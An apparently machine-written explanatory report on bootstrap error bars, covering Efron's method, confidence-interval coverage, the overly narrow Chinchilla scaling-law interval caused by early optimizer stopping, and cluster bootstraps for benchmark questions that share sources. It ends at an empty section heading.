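# Bootstrap error bars for machine-learned models and where they fail

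## How the bootstrap puts error bars on a fitted model

The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a calculated quantity using only the data that produced it. The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron introduced it in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979) as a method related to the older jackknife but more dependable. It has since become a common way to put error bars on quantities that have no convenient formula. To apply it to a fitted model, a computer refits the model many times, perhaps a thousand, on slightly different data.

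An error bar on a fitted model estimates how much the fit would vary across datasets of the same kind. Suppose a lab fits a straight line to 100 measured points and gets a slope of 2.0. A second lab with its own 100 points from the same source might get 2.1. The distribution of slopes over many such labs is called the sampling distribution, and its standard deviation is the standard error. The standard error measures parametric uncertainty, which is the uncertainty in a model's parameters, and so in its predictions, that comes from fitting to one finite dataset. It does not measure whether a straight line was the right shape for the data.

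Nobody has a thousand labs. Efron's idea was to let the one dataset stand in for the population it came from, and to draw new datasets from it by computer:

1. Draw n points at random, with replacement, from the n points in the dataset. The result is a bootstrap sample, in which some points appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the same estimator on the bootstrap sample. The estimator is whatever turns a dataset into a fitted value: an average, a least-squares fit, or a whole training run with its optimizer and stopping rule. Each such run is a refit.
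3. Repeat the first two steps B times and keep the B fitted values.
4. Take their standard deviation as the standard error, or read an interval off their percentiles.

Statisticians often replace an unknown quantity with an estimate of it, for instance when they put the sample's standard deviation into a formula that calls for the population's. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that the bootstrap does the same for the whole population, replacing it with the n observed points, each with probability 1/n. Each bootstrap sample then relates to the dataset as the dataset relates to the population. We can compute the difference between each refit and the original fit, and the distribution of these differences estimates the distribution of the difference between the original fit and the truth, which we can't observe.

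The refits scatter around the original fitted value, not the truth, so averaging even ten thousand of them usually gives no better estimate than the original fit. Random forests are one of a few exceptions. The refits serve only to estimate how accurate the original fit is. Some people distrust the bootstrap because it seems to make data out of nothing, but it would do that only if someone used the refits as extra data.

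Raising B, the number of refits, reduces only simulation noise. This noise changes the bootstrap standard error by about 1/√(2B) in relative terms, which is 5% at 200 refits and under 1% at 10,000. Efron advised in 1993 that 200 refits suffice for a standard error and 1,000 for an interval. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine work because, he argues, two people with the same data should not reach different answers due to their random number generators.

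One of Efron's 1979 examples was a fitted classifier. He drew two groups of ten points from two-dimensional bell curves, fitted a linear rule to separate them, and asked how much lower the error rate was on those points than on new ones. Because he had chosen the population, he could find the true gap by simulation. It averaged 6.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 14.3 from one dataset to the next. Bootstrap estimates, each made from a single dataset with 100 refits, averaged 5.7 for the mean and 13.1 for the standard deviation, which is close for a dataset of twenty points.

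### Ten numbers and their mean

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a mean. Hesterberg's article describes a student who timed the commercials in ten random half hours of basic cable. The times in minutes, rounded to two decimals, were 6.95, 7.62, 8.23, 8.52, 8.58, 10.01, 10.15, 10.35, 10.62 and 11.02, with a mean of 9.21.

A bootstrap sample is ten draws with replacement from that list, so 10.62 might appear three times and 6.95 not at all. Hesterberg drew 10,000 such samples and took the mean of each. The standard deviation of those means, called the bootstrap standard error, was 0.416. The usual formula s/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation, gives 0.441.

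Most of that difference has nothing to do with simulation noise. Each draw picks one of the n observed numbers with equal probability, so its variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, with n in the denominator. The usual formula divides by n − 1 instead, to make up for measuring distances from the sample's own mean. The mean of n independent draws has the variance of one draw divided by n, and therefore

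$$\text{SE}_{\text{boot}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\;\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With ten points the factor is 0.949, and 0.949 × 0.441 is 0.419. The last few thousandths are simulation noise.

For a single mean, the shortfall soon becomes negligible as n grows. But it depends on the size of the set each draw comes from, which can be far smaller than the dataset. Hesterberg once taught the bootstrap to the UK's Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to apply it to a survey of welfare cheating with only two people in each stratum, or separately sampled subgroup. Resampling within strata would have made the standard error too small by a factor of √(1/2), or about 29%, however many strata there were. Two remedies are to draw n − 1 points from each group instead of n, or to leave out one point from each group at random and draw n from the rest.

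### From a spread to an interval

A confidence interval is a range built to contain the true parameter in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) formally defines three common ways to compute one from the refits, two of which are described here. The standard-error interval is the original fit plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For the commercials, it runs from 8.39 to 10.02. The percentile interval is the middle 95% of the refits, here 8.38 to 9.99.

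The basic interval uses the gaps between the refits and the original fit. If the refits fall between 0.83 below and 0.78 above the original fit, the analyst assumes that the original fit is also between 0.83 below and 0.78 above the truth. Solving for the truth swaps the two distances, so the interval runs from 0.78 below the original fit to 0.83 above it, or from 8.42 to 10.03.

The choice between percentile and basic intervals hardly matters with ten well-behaved numbers, but it matters a good deal when the refits are skewed. Hesterberg has 23 telephone repair times, a few of them very long, with a mean of 16.5. The percentile interval is 10.1 to 25.4 and the basic interval is 7.6 to 22.9, so only the percentile interval extends further above the mean than below it. A good interval for these data should do so, because a sample that happens to miss the long repairs has a mean that is too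 low and a standard deviation that is too small, and the interval needs extra room above to make up for both. The basic interval is therefore asymmetric in the wrong direction. The percentile interval is asymmetric in the right direction, but by only about a third of the amount needed.

A fourth construction, the bootstrap t interval, does better on skewed data. For each refit, the analyst divides the difference between its estimate and the original estimate by that refit's own standard error, and uses the percentiles of this ratio in place of ±1.96. But every refit needs a standard error, and where no formula exists, computing it takes a second bootstrap inside the first.

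### Coverage, and how to measure it

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains its target. A 95% interval that contains the true value 80% of the time is too narrow, however it was derived. Researchers cannot measure coverage from a single real dataset because the true value is unknown, so they use simulation. They invent a population with a known parameter, generate many datasets from it, build an interval from each one as if the parameter were unknown, and count how many intervals contain the parameter.

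Lam did this 1,000 times with datasets of 100 points from an exponential distribution, a skewed distribution often used for waiting times. The target was the value below which 60% of the population falls. The method tested was Lam's own, meant for models so large that even one refit takes a lot of computation. It multiplies the typical gap between the refits and the original fit by a value from Student's t distribution, which is larger when there are fewer refits. The nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 92% of the time with one refit and 93% with two. Intervals from so few refits are very wide (the multiplier for one refit is 12.7), so the method saves computation but loses precision.

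For the mean of a few Gaussian numbers, simulation is unnecessary. Two effects make the standard-error interval too narrow. One is the factor √((n − 1)/n). The other is the multiplier 1.96, which would be right if the standard deviation were known exactly. With ten points it is itself a rough estimate, and the t interval found in textbooks allows for this with a multiplier of 2.262. The combined effect is 0.949 × 0.866, or 0.82. A bootstrap interval with the normal multiplier is thus about 82% as wide as the t interval, and it misses the truth 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%. Its coverage is about 90%. Hesterberg's figures give the same calculation for other sample sizes:

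| Points | Width relative to the t interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 40 | 96% | 94% |
| 80 | 98% | 94% |

The percentile interval has the same two faults and does slightly worse in small samples, because its endpoints also vary with the skew of the particular sample. Hesterberg thinks the common practice of using the bootstrap for small samples and formulas for large ones is backwards for this simple kind of interval. The textbook t interval is slow to become accurate when data are skewed. For an exponential population, it needs nearly 5,000 points before its miss rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%, while the percentile interval needs about 2,400 and the bootstrap t about 100.

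All these intervals are for the mean, so they are a poor guide to the next half hour of television. Only two of the ten original timings lie inside the percentile interval of 8.38 to 9.99. A prediction interval is built to contain a new observation, including its noise, and the usual formula gives a range of about 5.9 to 12.5 minutes for the next half hour. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards a point, while the prediction interval would level off at the natural spread of the half hours. Likewise, refitted curves bunch together as the dataset grows, but individual points still scatter around them as widely as before.

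### Other ways of drawing new data

When each data point is an input with a label, the analyst has to decide what to redraw. The pairs bootstrap redraws whole points, which suits data whose inputs and labels were both randomly sampled. It tolerates noise that is larger at some inputs than at others, but it handles rare inputs poorly. If a category occurs in only five points of a large dataset, about one bootstrap sample in 150 contains none of them, and the refit cannot estimate that category's coefficient. Roughly one in eight contains just one or two, which is in a way worse because the software still returns an estimate, even though it is mostly noise.

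The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed. The analyst fits the model, records each residual (the label minus the model's prediction), and makes a new label for every input by adding a randomly chosen residual to the prediction there. Efron proposed this for regression in the 1979 paper. It matches an experiment with inputs fixed in advance, and it avoids the trouble with rare categories. But it assumes that the errors have the same distribution at every input. It also treats the fitted curve as the truth, though no way of resampling detects a wrong shape. When Hesterberg fitted a straight line to plainly curved data, the refitted lines scattered evenly around the wrong line under both schemes.

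The parametric bootstrap generates new data from the fitted model itself. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes, the computer randomly draws a yes or no at each input using the predicted probability, then refits the model to the results. Hesterberg would consider this method for small datasets, because the assumed model makes the estimates more stable, but not for larger datasets, which can represent the population on their own.

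Two relatives of the bootstrap refit on smaller datasets drawn without replacement. The jackknife leaves out one point at a time, which takes n refits. Those refits lie very close together, since any two of them share almost all their data, so the formula has to magnify their spread:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{jack}}^2=\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_i\left(\hat\theta_{(i)}-\bar\theta\right)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_{(i)}$ is the estimate without point i and $\bar\theta$ is the average of these estimates. For a mean this reproduces s/√n exactly. Efron showed that the jackknife is in effect a straight-line approximation to the bootstrap, accurate when the estimate responds almost proportionally to small changes in how much each point counts. The median does not respond that way. Its jackknife variance never settles on the right value, however large the dataset, and comes out about twice too large on average, while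 the bootstrap gets the median right.

Subsampling refits the model on m points, with m well below n. Estimates from fewer points vary more, so when m is a small fraction of n, the analyst shrinks the spread of the refits by multiplying it by √(m/n). Without that step, the error bar describes a model fitted to m points instead of the original model fitted to n.

Drawing with replacement has a side effect of its own, which matters for any model that is sensitive to how many different examples it trains on. A single draw misses a particular point with probability 1 − 1/n. All n draws miss it with probability

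$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)^n\;\longrightarrow\;\frac1e\approx 0.368,$$

so a bootstrap sample holds on average about 63.2% of the distinct points in the original dataset. (With only ten points the figure is 65.1%.) The remaining places go to repeats. In a large dataset about 37% of the points are absent from a given bootstrap sample, 37% appear once, 18% twice and 8% more often.

A bootstrap sample is therefore the original dataset with random whole-number weights. Google's statisticians use this to find the uncertainty in the average number of words per search query, where the data is spread over tens of thousands of machines. They give each user a random weight with these same frequencies instead of drawing samples. Each machine generates the weight from the user's cookie, so every machine gets the same weight for that user.

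### When the substitution works

Efron argued mostly from examples, and proofs followed two years later. In *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap*, Bickel and Freedman (1981) showed that the method is valid in many situations and gave counter-examples. A sequel, *Bootstrapping Regression Models* (1981), proves the corresponding result for least-squares regression. "Valid" here means that as n grows, the distribution of the refits around the original fit approaches the distribution of the original fit around the truth. The textbook chapter *The Bootstrap* gives the rule of thumb that the method will be valid if the estimate obeys a central limit theorem, meaning that the distribution of its errors approaches a bell curve as data accumulate. For a mean, this requires a population with finite variance, which rules out some very heavy-tailed distributions.

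Singh (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of Efron's Bootstrap*, proved that for the standardized mean (the error of the mean, measured in standard errors) the bootstrap is more accurate than the normal curve once the sample is large enough, provided the data do not fall on an evenly spaced grid. The bootstrap is more accurate because the refits inherit some of the population's skew, while a normal curve is symmetric. The result does not cover small samples or the unstandardized mean. *The Bootstrap* has a small trial on the unstandardized mean of 20 exponentially distributed numbers, with 250 refits. The true probability of landing more than two standard errors too low was 0.0098, and the bootstrap's estimate of 0.0080 was much closer than the normal curve's 0.0228. At one standard error too low, the true probability was 0.156. There the normal curve was more accurate, with an estimate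 of 0.159 against the bootstrap's 0.116.

In practice, an analyst who wants to trust a bootstrap error bar needs four things to be true.

The bootstrap requires the data points to be independent draws from the population of interest. Copying each of the ten commercial timings ten times lowers the bootstrap standard error of the mean from 0.42 to 0.13 without adding any information. Real datasets contain less obvious repetition, such as several exam questions about one passage, and the usual remedy is to resample whole groups of related points. The points must also represent the population of interest. Bootstrap samples contain only points from the original dataset, so the spread of the refits does not account for kinds of data that the dataset lacks.

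The bootstrap also needs the estimate to change smoothly as the data change. The largest value in a dataset is the standard counterexample. A fresh dataset would almost certainly have a different maximum, yet about 63.2% of bootstrap samples contain the old maximum and return it exactly. The bootstrap can also fail when the estimate has a kink. Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, discuss the absolute value of a mean when the true mean is zero, where the refits follow the wrong distribution no matter how much data there is. Drawing far fewer than n points each time fixes all the realistic failures they knew of, but it loses some precision where the ordinary bootstrap would have worked.

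The bootstrap requires many more data points than parameters. When a model with p coefficients is fitted to n points, it fits some of the noise, so its residuals are smaller than the real errors. In linear regression, the residual bootstrap then gives standard errors that are √((n − p)/n) times the correct size. With 100 points, they are 5% too small for 10 coefficients and 29% too small for 50.

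Finally, each refit must repeat on its bootstrap sample everything the analyst did to the original dataset, including any choice among models, because all of it is part of the estimator. *Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Systems Biology Models* (Mitra and Hlavacek, 2019) describes each refit as roughly the result of repeating both the experiment and the optimization. The refits differ only because their data differ if the optimizer always finds the one best solution, but any bias in the optimizer, for example towards a local minimum near its starting point, carries over to the interval. Starting each refit from the original solution saves computing time, but if the optimizer then stops after a few steps, the refits will barely move from that solution and the error bar will be too narrow, however many refits are run.

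## The Chinchilla scaling law: refits that stopped too early

One of the best-known fits in machine learning was published with an error bar about 50 times too narrow because the optimizer stopped too soon. The fit estimates how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger language model and more training text, a choice that matters because a lab can usually make only one attempt. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind to find the best split. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The formula is called the Chinchilla scaling law after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team then built using the results.

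### Five constants and one ratio

The law predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token, from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite training data. The law itself has only five parameters (E, A, B, α and β), and each trained model provides one data point.

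Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed budget C, a larger N means a smaller D. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β at the best split. Solving for N gives

$$N_{\text{opt}}=G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{1-a},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where G is a constant that depends on the other parameters. The ratio a therefore decides how to spend a growing budget. If a is 0.5, a lab with 100 times more compute should make the model 10 times larger and use 10 times more text. An earlier study by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had put a at 0.73, which would mean a model 29 times larger and only 3.5 times more text.

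Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law by minimizing the Huber loss of r, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed loss for each run. The Huber loss is r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond it, so one bad run cannot dominate the fit as it could with squared errors. They set δ to 0.001, which means that the penalty grows only linearly once the law misses a run by more than about 0.1%. Because no formula gives the minimum, they searched for it with L-BFGS, an algorithm that reduces the loss step by step, from 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result.

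### An interval 0.001 wide

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. The best points along the training curves gave 0.50, with an 80% interval of 0.488 to 0.502. Comparing models of different sizes at the same compute budget gave 0.49, with an interval of 0.462 to 0.534. The five-parameter law gave 0.46, with an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. The third interval is about 70 times narrower than the second and does not contain the point estimate of 0.46.

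All three intervals came from 100 refits, each on 80% of the data. If the team drew the 80% without replacement, that alone would have made the intervals too narrow by a factor of two. The variance of refits on m of n points around the original fit is then proportional to 1/m − 1/n, while the correct variance is proportional to 1/n, so at m = 0.8n the standard deviation is half what it should be. Sampling without replacement can't explain a factor close to 50.

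Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI repeated the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). DeepMind had not published the individual runs' losses, but one figure in its paper showed the runs as colored dots. The file stored the figure as drawing instructions, so the researchers could read each run's model size and compute from its dot's position, and its loss from the dot's color to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, dropped five that fitted badly, and ran an ordinary pairs bootstrap with 4,000 refits on the other 240. They got a = 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so its width is 2 × 1.28 × 0.018 = 0.046, roughly 50 times the width of the published interval.

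They also calculated how many runs an interval as narrow as the published one would require. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower than one from 240 runs needs 50² = 2,500 times as many runs. That is 600,000 runs (about 508,000 with the unrounded ratio of 46), and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

The 2022 point estimate of a was also wrong, at more than three standard errors below the new one. The 2022 law implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The new fit gives about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues list several later analyses that relied on the faulty constants, including some of their own.

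One objection is that reading numbers off a figure adds noise, which widens intervals. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, tested this with a program that reads coordinates at the precision stored in the file. They decoded 115 runs from a different DeepMind figure, which shows loss as a position on an axis instead of a color. Their interval for *a* was about 0.045 wide and centered near 0.50.

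### Why the refits did not move

Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the 2022 paper's lead authors, later explained that the code had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging divides the loss by 400, which doesn't move its minimum but does make the slope and the improvement per step 400 times smaller. The optimizer stops when either one falls below a fixed tolerance, so it stopped too early.

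A simplified case with one parameter θ shows how stopping too early can shrink the error bar to zero. Suppose the average loss near its minimum m is (k/2)(θ − m)², where k measures how sharply the loss curves. Its slope is k(θ − m), so an optimizer that stops once the size of the slope is below a tolerance τ can stop anywhere within τ/k of the minimum. Each bootstrap sample has a slightly different minimum, and the bootstrap is supposed to measure the spread of these minima. If they all lie within τ/k of the point where the refits start, every refit returns that starting point without taking a step, and the measured spread is zero. Summing the loss over n runs instead of averaging it replaces k with nk, which makes the stopping distance n times smaller.

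The Chinchilla fit was especially prone to stopping too early. Its Huber loss limits the slope from any single run to 0.001, so the slope of the average loss with respect to log E can't exceed 0.001 either. By default, the L-BFGS routine in SciPy, a Python library, stops when the slope falls to 0.00001, so the search would start with a slope at most 100 times the stopping threshold. If the loss were summed over the 400 runs instead of averaged, the slope could be as high as 0.4.

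The fitting loss also hardly curves in some directions of the law's parameter space. At 100 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 and multiplying B by 1.66 leaves the data term unchanged, so only runs with much more or much less text can distinguish the two settings. In the replication, the standard error of β is 0.02 and that of B is 62% of its value, which is close to this trade-off. In such directions k is small, and the optimizer can stop far from the minimum.

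The main fit stopped early, at a = 0.454 instead of 0.513. Each refit also stopped early, with its parameters still close to their starting values, so the 10th and 90th percentiles reflected how far the optimizer had moved before stopping.

Sun and Xiao reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit. The shared start alone does not cause the problem, though. Besiroglu and colleagues also skipped the grid of starting values in their refits, but they ran a related algorithm, BFGS, to convergence and got a wide interval.

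### Checks that would have caught it

The easiest check is to multiply the loss by 1,000 and fit again. This doesn't move the minimum, so if the fitted constants change, the optimizer had not reached it.

A second check is to count the refits that never left their starting values. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports this count for ordinary fits. In 107 of 900 fits of the Chinchilla law, the pair A and B ended within one part in a million of a starting value. For another scaling law, the count was 510 of 900. These fits used several starting points and a global search as a fallback, so neither precaution guarantees that every parameter moves.

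Analysts can also rerun a sample of the refits from widely separated starting points and compare the results. For a five-parameter law the results should agree, though for neural networks the random starting point adds its own spread. Analysts can also measure coverage on artificial runs generated from a known law. This takes more computation than the other checks, but it would also expose a mistake in the resampling, such as the 80% draws.

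None of these checks proves that a fit is the best one possible. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, wrote an algorithm that does. It divides the parameter space into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the loss in each box, and discards any box whose bound is above the best loss already found. They also ran the standard procedure from 3,125 starting points on four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's, and its final loss was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Premature stopping may explain part of this gap, because their objective averages the loss and they kept SciPy's default tolerances. Adding starting points did not reliably help, since a grid of 32 gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125 on runs from Meta's Llama 3.

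### What a converged bootstrap still leaves out

The standard error of 0.018 is the parametric uncertainty of one law fitted to one set of 240 runs. Every refit shares several choices made before the resampling.

The decision to drop data affects the fit. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues removed had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar budgets. Including these runs leaves the estimate of a at 0.512 but raises its standard error from 0.018 to 0.032. The estimate of the data exponent β changes much more. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports a fit to 235 of the same 245 runs, leaving out the 10 trained on the least text. Its scaling law treats a model's width and depth separately.

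| Runs kept | Data exponent | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| All 245 | 0.452 | 0.054 |
| 240 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| 235 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

The error shrinks as the fit uses fewer runs, because the remaining runs follow the chosen law more closely. Each figure is reasonable for the runs it describes, but the exponent changes by 0.11 from the top row to the bottom, and a reader who saw only the last row would think it was known to within 0.01.

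Refitting the law also cannot reveal whether its form is wrong, meaning that no setting of its five constants reproduces the truth. The same was true of Hesterberg's straight line through curved data. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs of this problem when straight-line fits to the first, middle and last third of their best points had different slopes, but they left it for future work. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla law with an alternative on several collections of runs. On one collection, the two laws explained 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation. On a sparser selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla law's error far outside the fitted range was 9.8, against 1.6 for the alternative.

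Researchers choose the sizes of the runs, so the runs are not a random sample. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, includes refits on chosen subsets of runs. Fits to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter put the optimal ratio for large compute budgets below 18, and fits to runs with at least 22 put it above 22. A bootstrap within either subset would not reveal this disagreement. The survey also found that over half of the papers gave little or no detail about how they fitted their curves, so readers could not check whether the fitting stopped too early.

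The bootstrap also misses errors that all runs share. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's table differ from those implied by the models' listed dimensions, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. They refitted the law using three versions of the counts, with 4,000 bootstrap samples for each. The optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter in all three refits, which is good evidence that this error doesn't change the practical advice. Adding a constant to every model's count had a larger effect, with α ranging from 0.199 to 0.481 depending on the constant. Such an error could arise if some studies include a component that others omit.

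The value of a also depends on the training text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) collects published values of a, including three that the Chinese lab DeepSeek obtained on different text collections. These three, all fitted by comparing models at fixed budgets, are 0.450, 0.524 and 0.578. They differ by several times 0.018, so the Chinchilla interval is little help in predicting a for a model trained on other data.

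These problems get worse the further the law is extrapolated. DeepMind's largest fixed-budget runs used 3 × 10²¹ operations. At 10²⁶ operations, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their refits, even assuming that the law still holds there. Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the most extreme laws that fit the four sets of runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest training budget, these laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Extrapolating with an imperfect model is a separate problem, which this report discusses again for interatomic potentials.

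### Resampled intervals in newer scaling laws

Recent papers vary in how well they guard against the 2022 failure. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) uses the standard method, with 1,500 refits on resampled whole runs. It also plots fitted constants against each other, which reveals trade-offs, like the one between B and β, that separate error bars don't show.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a wild bootstrap, a variant of the residual bootstrap that gives each run its own residual back with a randomly chosen sign. Unlike the ordinary version, it allows the noise to differ between runs. But each of the 4,000 refits starts from the original solution, which is harmless only if the optimizer converges. The procedure also discards refits that fail, which may remove the samples with the most unusual constants and so narrow the interval.

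Some exponents come from so few points that resampling breaks down. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives a bootstrap standard error of 0.16 for one exponent, where the regression formula gave 0.13. For another exponent, the researchers had only three points and judged the bootstrap essentially degenerate. With three points, one bootstrap sample in nine repeats a single point three times, which determines no slope, and two in three contain only two distinct points, which a line fits exactly. The researchers added a fourth point to get a more cautious estimate.

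## Benchmark accuracy when questions come from shared sources

A language model's accuracy on a benchmark is a simple fitted parameter. The analyst assumes that the model answers each question correctly with the same probability p. If each of the N questions is scored 1 or 0, the best-fitting p is the mean score.

We can compute the bootstrap standard error here without simulation. The average squared distance of the scores from their mean is p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the measured accuracy. With N questions, the standard error is therefore √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N), which is also the textbook formula for a proportion. Statisticians call the interval p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors the Wald interval. A model with 80 correct answers out of 100 has a standard error of 4 percentage points and a Wald interval from about 72% to 88%.

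The usual bootstrap interval assumes that questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. GSM-Symbolic consists of school maths problems generated from templates, with many variants of each template that differ in names and numbers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from only 12 software repositories. Other benchmarks ask several questions about one text or include many texts by one person. A model that misunderstands one variant of a template will probably fail on the others too, so ten variants carry much less information than ten unrelated problems. Results on related tasks, or on successive snapshots of a physical simulation, are correlated in the same way.

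### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how similar results are within a group. Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, define it for experiments that record many neurons in each animal:

$$\rho=\frac{s^2_{\text{between}}}{s^2_{\text{between}}+s^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here s²_between is the variance between group averages and s²_within is the variance within groups. If ρ is 0, knowing a question's group doesn't help predict its result, and if ρ is 1, all questions in a group have the same result.

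Suppose each group has m questions, each score has variance σ², and any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's mean adds up m variances and m(m − 1) covariances and divides by m²:

$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the questions were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, a term from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and its square root is the factor by which the standard error grows. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

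A benchmark of 100 problems might consist of ten variants of each of ten templates. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic. With that value, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, so the 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error rises from 4 points to 11, and the interval runs from 58% to the maximum of 100%.

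Adding more variants of each template would hardly reduce the standard error, because the part of the variance that comes from differences between templates shrinks only when templates are added. With 20 templates and the same ρ, going from five to ten variants of each doubles the number of problems but lowers the standard error by only about 2%.

The industrial-maintenance benchmark *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ, the correlation in correctness between questions from the same rule, averaged 0.896 over 30 models. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark's accuracy estimate is only as precise as one from about 130 independent questions. The 95% interval around an accuracy of 75% therefore widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5.

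Even a tiny ρ can have the same effect when groups are large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the ten best models on a public leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. For each pair of models adjacent in rank, ρ was calculated from the difference between their scores on each question. For most pairs, ρ was around 0.001 and the design effect was modest. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, ρ was 0.036 because the gap between them came mainly from a few subjects, and the design effect was 31.5. If the questions were independent, 432 of them would be enough to detect this 6.6-point gap 80% of the time. Allowing for subjects raises the requirement to 13,621, which is more than the benchmark contains. By the same standard, the benchmark is too small to separate four of the nine neighboring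 pairs if questions are treated as independent, and six after allowing for subjects.

### Resampling groups

The cluster bootstrap handles the dependence without needing ρ:

1. Draw G groups at random, with replacement, from the G groups in the benchmark.
2. Keep every question in each drawn group, and count the group twice if it came up twice.
3. Compute the accuracy on the resulting set of questions.
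4. Repeat many times, and turn the spread into a standard error or an interval as before.

Questions that a model gets right or wrong together are now drawn or left out of the bootstrap sample together, so the refits vary about as much as they would with new groups. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, describes this as the only procedure that works for every model fitted to grouped data. When groups differ in size, the number of questions varies between bootstrap samples, so step 3 must divide by the number drawn.

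The hierarchical bootstrap adds a draw inside each group. After drawing a group of m questions, the analyst draws m questions from it with replacement, and does the same at any lower levels in the data.

Drawing questions again within each resampled group makes the interval too wide. A group's measured average already contains the noise from its particular questions, so resampling whole groups captures the variation both within and between groups. The extra draw adds the within-group noise a second time. With many groups and a ρ of 0.11, the hierarchical interval is about 22% too wide for groups of three and 10% too wide for groups of 30.

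Resampling only the lowest level is a far worse mistake. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, built a benchmark for AI agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. It has 15 apps and 387 task templates, called scenarios, such as sending someone money. Each scenario comes in many configurations with different stored data, visual themes and starting screens, and an agent attempts each configuration several times. Their bootstrap resamples scenarios within each app, then configuration settings within each scenario, then attempts. It averages the results within each app before averaging across apps.

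In simulated data with success rates and noise levels taken from real evaluations, nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 17% of the time when the bootstrap resampled only attempts, 56% when it also resampled configurations, and 95% when it resampled scenarios too. Repeated attempts at the same configuration vary very little, since agents failed every attempt at about 68% of the real configurations and succeeded every time at the other 32%. The simulated data had the same levels of grouping as the bootstrap, so the 95% coverage doesn't show what happens if real data have a level that the analyst has missed.

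### One hundred problems from fewer templates

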